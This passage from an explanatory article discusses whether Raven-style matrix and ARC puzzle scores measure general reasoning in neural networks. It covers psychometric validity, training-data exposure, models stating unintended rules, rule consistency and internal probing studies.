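Xu and colleagues also trained nine open models on 1.25 million puzzles of 250 kinds. The first set in the table contains kinds used in this training, and the second contains kinds left out of it. Their best video model, based on Wan2.2, scored 0.821 on the first set, well ahead of Nano Banana Pro. On the second set it scored 0.651, behind both Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0 Pro. It had still gained some general ability, since the original Wan2.2 scored only 0.304 on the second set, and training raised the model's average on V-ReasonBench from 10.2% to 38.2%.

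## What a human intelligence test measures in a network

Raven's test has no obvious link to what it measures, unlike a driving test, because hardly anyone needs to complete patterns at school or at work. Yang and Kunda call it a theory-motivated test. Raven started from Spearman's idea of general intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, so psychologists had to show statistically that the scores reflected it. Those statistics are about people and don't automatically apply to a neural network that solves the same puzzles.

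### How the test earned its standing

People who do well on the matrices also tend to do well on other common intelligence tests. Weber, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, explain that psychologists usually interpret this by placing general intelligence above 16 broad abilities, such as short-term memory and visual processing. Reasoning typically contributes the most to general intelligence, so a reasoning test is a fair stand-in for it, though not a complete measure.

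The correlations are far from perfect. *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* describes the link between Raven's advanced test and general intelligence as substantial, but apparently weaker than commonly assumed. In *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, people from schools and clubs for the gifted took a newer matrix test. Their scores had a correlation of 0.53 with Raven's advanced test, 0.46 with their self-reported IQs and 0.30 with their maths grades. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores shared 28%, 21% and 9% of their variation with those measures. The true links may be stronger, because many participants had top marks on the measures used for comparison.

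The items also have to be new to the person, because psychologists define this kind of reasoning as solving problems that acquired knowledge doesn't solve. Someone who had memorised the answers would get full marks, but those marks wouldn't predict anything else. By the 1990s Raven's items had become too well known, so new versions came out in 1998, with each new item matched in difficulty to an old one.

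Raven also wanted the total score to mark a person's position on a scale. The items are therefore similar in kind and get steadily harder, so a person who fails one is unlikely to solve those that follow.

### Why a matrix score does not give a model an IQ

DiT-S, one of the GenRAVEN diffusion models, trained on 140,000 matrices from the same program that made its test. The 300 people in a recent eye-tracking study had two practice items (von Gugelberg, 2026, *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*). DiT-S can only produce matrices, so it has no other abilities that its score could correlate with.

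An IQ shows where a person ranks among people of the same age. The average is 100, and 130 is higher than about 98% of the group. An IQ of 130 is only interesting because it helps predict how a person will do on other tasks. A network's correct answers could be converted to an IQ using the table for people, but DiT-S might reach 130 without being able to read, so its score wouldn't support the same predictions.

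General-purpose language models have many abilities, so the correlations between those abilities can at least be calculated. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. This factor looks like Spearman's *g*, although it may mostly reflect newer and larger models being better at everything.

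Scores on RAVEN's picture puzzles, however, correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. If that figure covers all ten models in the study, its 95% interval runs from −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be as strong as it is in people, or zero. The picture scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract reasoning, but that figure comes from only six models and its interval runs from 0.20 to 0.99. There isn't yet enough evidence to treat a matrix score as a measure of a model's general ability.

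The test's scale is also a problem because it assumes that everyone finds the same items hard. Haznitrama and colleagues compared the order of item difficulty for people and models across their three tests. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in this order about as closely as people resembled each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human order was near zero or negative. Two solvers with the same total score may therefore have solved quite different puzzles.

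### Building an answer or eliminating options

Even people can choose the correct answer without working out the rule. About 50 years ago the psychologist Richard Snow recorded people's eye movements during Raven's test and asked them how they had solved it. Some used what he called constructive matching, studying the matrix and building the answer in their heads before looking for it among the options. Others used what he called response elimination, going back and forth between the matrix and the options to rule out candidates. Later researchers found a mixture of the two, in which people work out one rule, remove the options that break it and then look for the next rule.

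A solver can eliminate wrong options while knowing little about a matrix's rule. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* gives the example of a matrix in which the last panel of each row gains an extra element. An option with fewer elements than the middle panels must be wrong, so a solver can discard it without knowing what the extra element is or where it goes.

Von Gugelberg found that people with higher reasoning scores switched less often between the matrix and the options, spent a larger share of their time on the matrix, and waited longer before first looking at the options. They also adapted more as the test changed. *The Development of Relational Reasoning* reports that constructive matching becomes more common during childhood and is associated with better scores in both children and adults. Older children and adults also used elimination more on hard puzzles, probably as a fallback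 when they couldn't construct the answer.

Psychologists have tried to block elimination. A "no correct answer" option like IMak's helps, but it is more thorough to remove the options. In DESIGMA, the computer test that Weber and colleagues used, people build the missing panel by clicking on symbols. There are six groups of four symbols, and any of the 24 can be in or out, which allows

2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

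answers, so a random guess is almost never right. According to *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*, there is evidence that this format makes matrices a better measure of reasoning.

Counting the rules a person solves, as well as the items, shows partial knowledge. The 18 items in Weber and colleagues' first study contained 48 rules. The 198 students solved an average of 6.9 items (38%) but 30.1 rules (63%). In a second study, the number of rules solved predicted students' grades better than the number of items solved, especially for students with lower scores. Researchers could score networks the same way on matrices with several rules.

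A network that has to produce its own panel is in much the same position as someone taking DESIGMA, who has to construct the answer instead of choosing it from a set of options. But the network has still trained on puzzles, which removing the options doesn't change.

### Puzzles the model may have seen

The public text that large models train on may include test items with their solutions. Most of the direct evidence comes from a test related to Raven's, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to another grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) note in *PotARCin* that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on public ARC puzzles, and they think other leading models probably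 did too.

One way to check the effect of exposure is to test models on new puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote new puzzles for ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles public since 2023. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside". Eight language models averaged 54.4% on the public puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones.

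Some of the 23-point gap may be due to the new puzzles being harder, rather than to exposure. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the count appears as stripes laid over the grid, while the old ones mostly used separate bars. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, which fits either explanation. Raven's publishers dealt with this problem by matching the difficulty of old and new items. Testing people on both sets of grid puzzles would show how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

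Another result shows the effect of training more clearly. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on three solved examples of each new puzzle, then tested it on fresh grids. It got 17.6% right. When they retrained it on 24 examples of each puzzle, it got 77.4% right. The best language model got 63.5%, but the language models had seen only three examples per puzzle, so the comparison doesn't show which system reasons better. Because the same design can score low or high depending on its training, its score can't be read as a fixed trait, the way psychologists read a person's score.

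### Right answer, wrong rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve ConceptARC's 480 test grids and state the rule behind each answer. The models received the grids as either numbers or images and could run Python code. The researchers classified each stated rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the intended idea) or incorrect.

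In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the arbitrary number that coded their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest colours and take the one with the second-lowest code. This happened to give the right answer, so Claude would get full credit on a test that checks only answers.

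| Model | Numbers: correct grids | Share of these with an unintended or incorrect rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right and gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 7% of those. That makes o3 look far more dependent on shortcuts. However, the researchers couldn't classify the rules for roughly another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the missing data make the size of the gap uncertain. People also never saw the colour codes, so they couldn't be misled by them.

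With images, by contrast, judging the models by their answers alone underestimates how well they found rules. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

A model could state a rule that played no part in its answer. The researchers found that the rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined, which makes pure invention unlikely. But when they ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases.

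### One rule, many uses

Another approach is to test the same rule repeatedly. Mondorf and colleagues gave the models ten test grids for each new puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the language models, solved at least one grid in 93.2% of puzzles and all ten in 23.2%. Its overall accuracy was 63.5%. Two extreme cases help to interpret this:

| | At least one of ten correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
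| The model either has the rule or doesn't | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Every grid is a separate gamble | almost 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |

The figures lie between the two. The model solved all ten grids far more often than it would have by chance, so it must have had something like the rule in many puzzles. In most puzzles, though, it had either a partial rule or a full one that it couldn't apply reliably.

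PotARCin tests five uses of each ARC puzzle's rule. A model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five examples follow it, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Five models from 2026 solved 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, which were probably harder, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

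Much of this drop would be expected by chance, since a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different uses exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five repeats of a single use did so in 20.2%. Varying the use exposed more failures, but repetition alone would have exposed most of them.

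They also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. On the public puzzles, when a model's program was correct but another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. But a fully correct program disagrees with every wrong answer by definition, so the 21.1% can only come from programs that passed the puzzle's own examples and failed elsewhere. A more important measure is how often a model that can write the correct program still makes a mistake. Even that measure has limits, because the model answered each question in a new conversation, without seeing its program, and the study has no scores for people on the five tests.

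### Looking for rules inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity in far more detail than that of a person taking Raven's test. Shang and colleagues did this with their networks for matching rows by rule, which had trained on 35 of the 40 rules. A network turns each row into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Rows that follow the same rule form a cloud of points, and the network can distinguish two rules if the distance between their clouds is large compared with the clouds' width.

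The researchers made this precise. For rules a and b, the expected error is

ε = H(SNR)

where H(x) is the area under the standard normal curve above x, and SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio. Its main ingredient is the signal,

‖cₐ − c_b‖² / Rₐ²

which is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, divided by the mean squared radius of cloud a. A ratio of 0 gives an error of 50%, which is guessing, and a ratio of 1 gives 16%. The formula closely predicted the errors of all four networks they tested, so the clouds do capture what the networks could tell apart.

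With the raw pixels, the error on the left-out rules was 47.5%, close to guessing, and it fell as the information passed through each network. On a set of 130 puzzles, the best network, SCL, had an error of 26.8%, compared with 27.0% for 25 people. Pairs of rules that were harder for SCL also tended to be harder for people, with a correlation of 0.62, and people took longer over them, with a correlation of 0.90.

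The clouds also suggest how the networks handled an unfamiliar rule. During training, the rows for left-out rules moved into the part of the space occupied by the 35 training rules. A network may therefore represent a new rule by its resemblance to old ones. "Constant shape", for example, has something in common with both "constant number" and "OR on shape". This works only as far as the old rules cover the new one. A person might reasonably do the same, and Shang and colleagues point out that people come to the test "pre-trained" by life. None of these networks had to produce a panel, however, so the result concerns recognising rules.

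Mondorf and colleagues looked for similar structure in language models. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after it read the examples for a puzzle, then checked whether puzzles with the same kind of change, such as recolouring or moving objects, had similar states. In the middle layers, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same kind of change than to that of one with a different kind 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 71.6%, so appearance explains little of the similarity.

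VARC's internal codes were even better organised, at 86.2%, but with three examples per puzzle it solved only 17.6% of the test grids. A network can evidently sort puzzles by the kind of change they need without being able to make that change.

### Behaviour or mechanism

There is a good case for not asking more of networks than of people. People also bring prior experience to the test, and they learn as they go. Von Gugelberg found that people differed more in how their approach changed over the course of the test than in how they responded to harder items, possibly because some learn more than others from the rules in earlier items. Psychologists also study coaching, as in *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, which scores people rule by rule. Nobody can see a rule in a person's head, so a teacher decides that a pupil understands addition because the pupil keeps getting new sums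 right. It would be odd to reject the same evidence from a network.

If having a rule means behaving in a certain way, this argument is right, and the remaining question is how far the behaviour extends. A network that had stored all 55 of GenRAVEN's size sums would have the rule only for sizes from 0 to 9. Sinha and colleagues' memory network, which handled fillers withheld from the training puzzles, has a much wider rule. On this view, a network can have a rule despite long training, but the test has to go further beyond the training puzzles than it would for a person.

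If having a rule means containing a mechanism that computes it, a table of 55 sums doesn't have the rule, even though its answers are always correct. Failure doesn't prove that the mechanism is missing either, since DiT-S/1 completed far more panels with a better sampler and the same weights.

A network can have a mechanism for applying a rule even if people use a different one. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) describes a scale from systems that only reproduce human output to systems that also share the inner workings. It puts language models near the first end and compares such systems to aeroplanes, which fly without working like birds. The distinction matters when a network is used to explain human thought. But a pocket calculator has a mechanism for addition, even though it doesn't add the way a pupil does. SCL's human-like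 pattern of errors is therefore interesting to psychologists, but it isn't needed to show that SCL has learned a rule, and it doesn't prove that SCL works as people do.

A network may form clusters of similar puzzles without using them when it answers, so finding the clusters doesn't establish a mechanism. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the internal state to see whether the answer changes with it. The worked GenRAVEN matrix would suit such an experiment, because the missing size is 5 under addition but would be 4 under a progression. Researchers could take the internal state that a network forms for a progression on size and insert it while the network completes this matrix. If the size changed reliably from 5 to 4, and the same swap worked with other numbers, the network would be using something that acts as a rule. If the panel turned to nonsense, or copied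 a size from the matrix that supplied the state, the state would have held something more specific than a rule.
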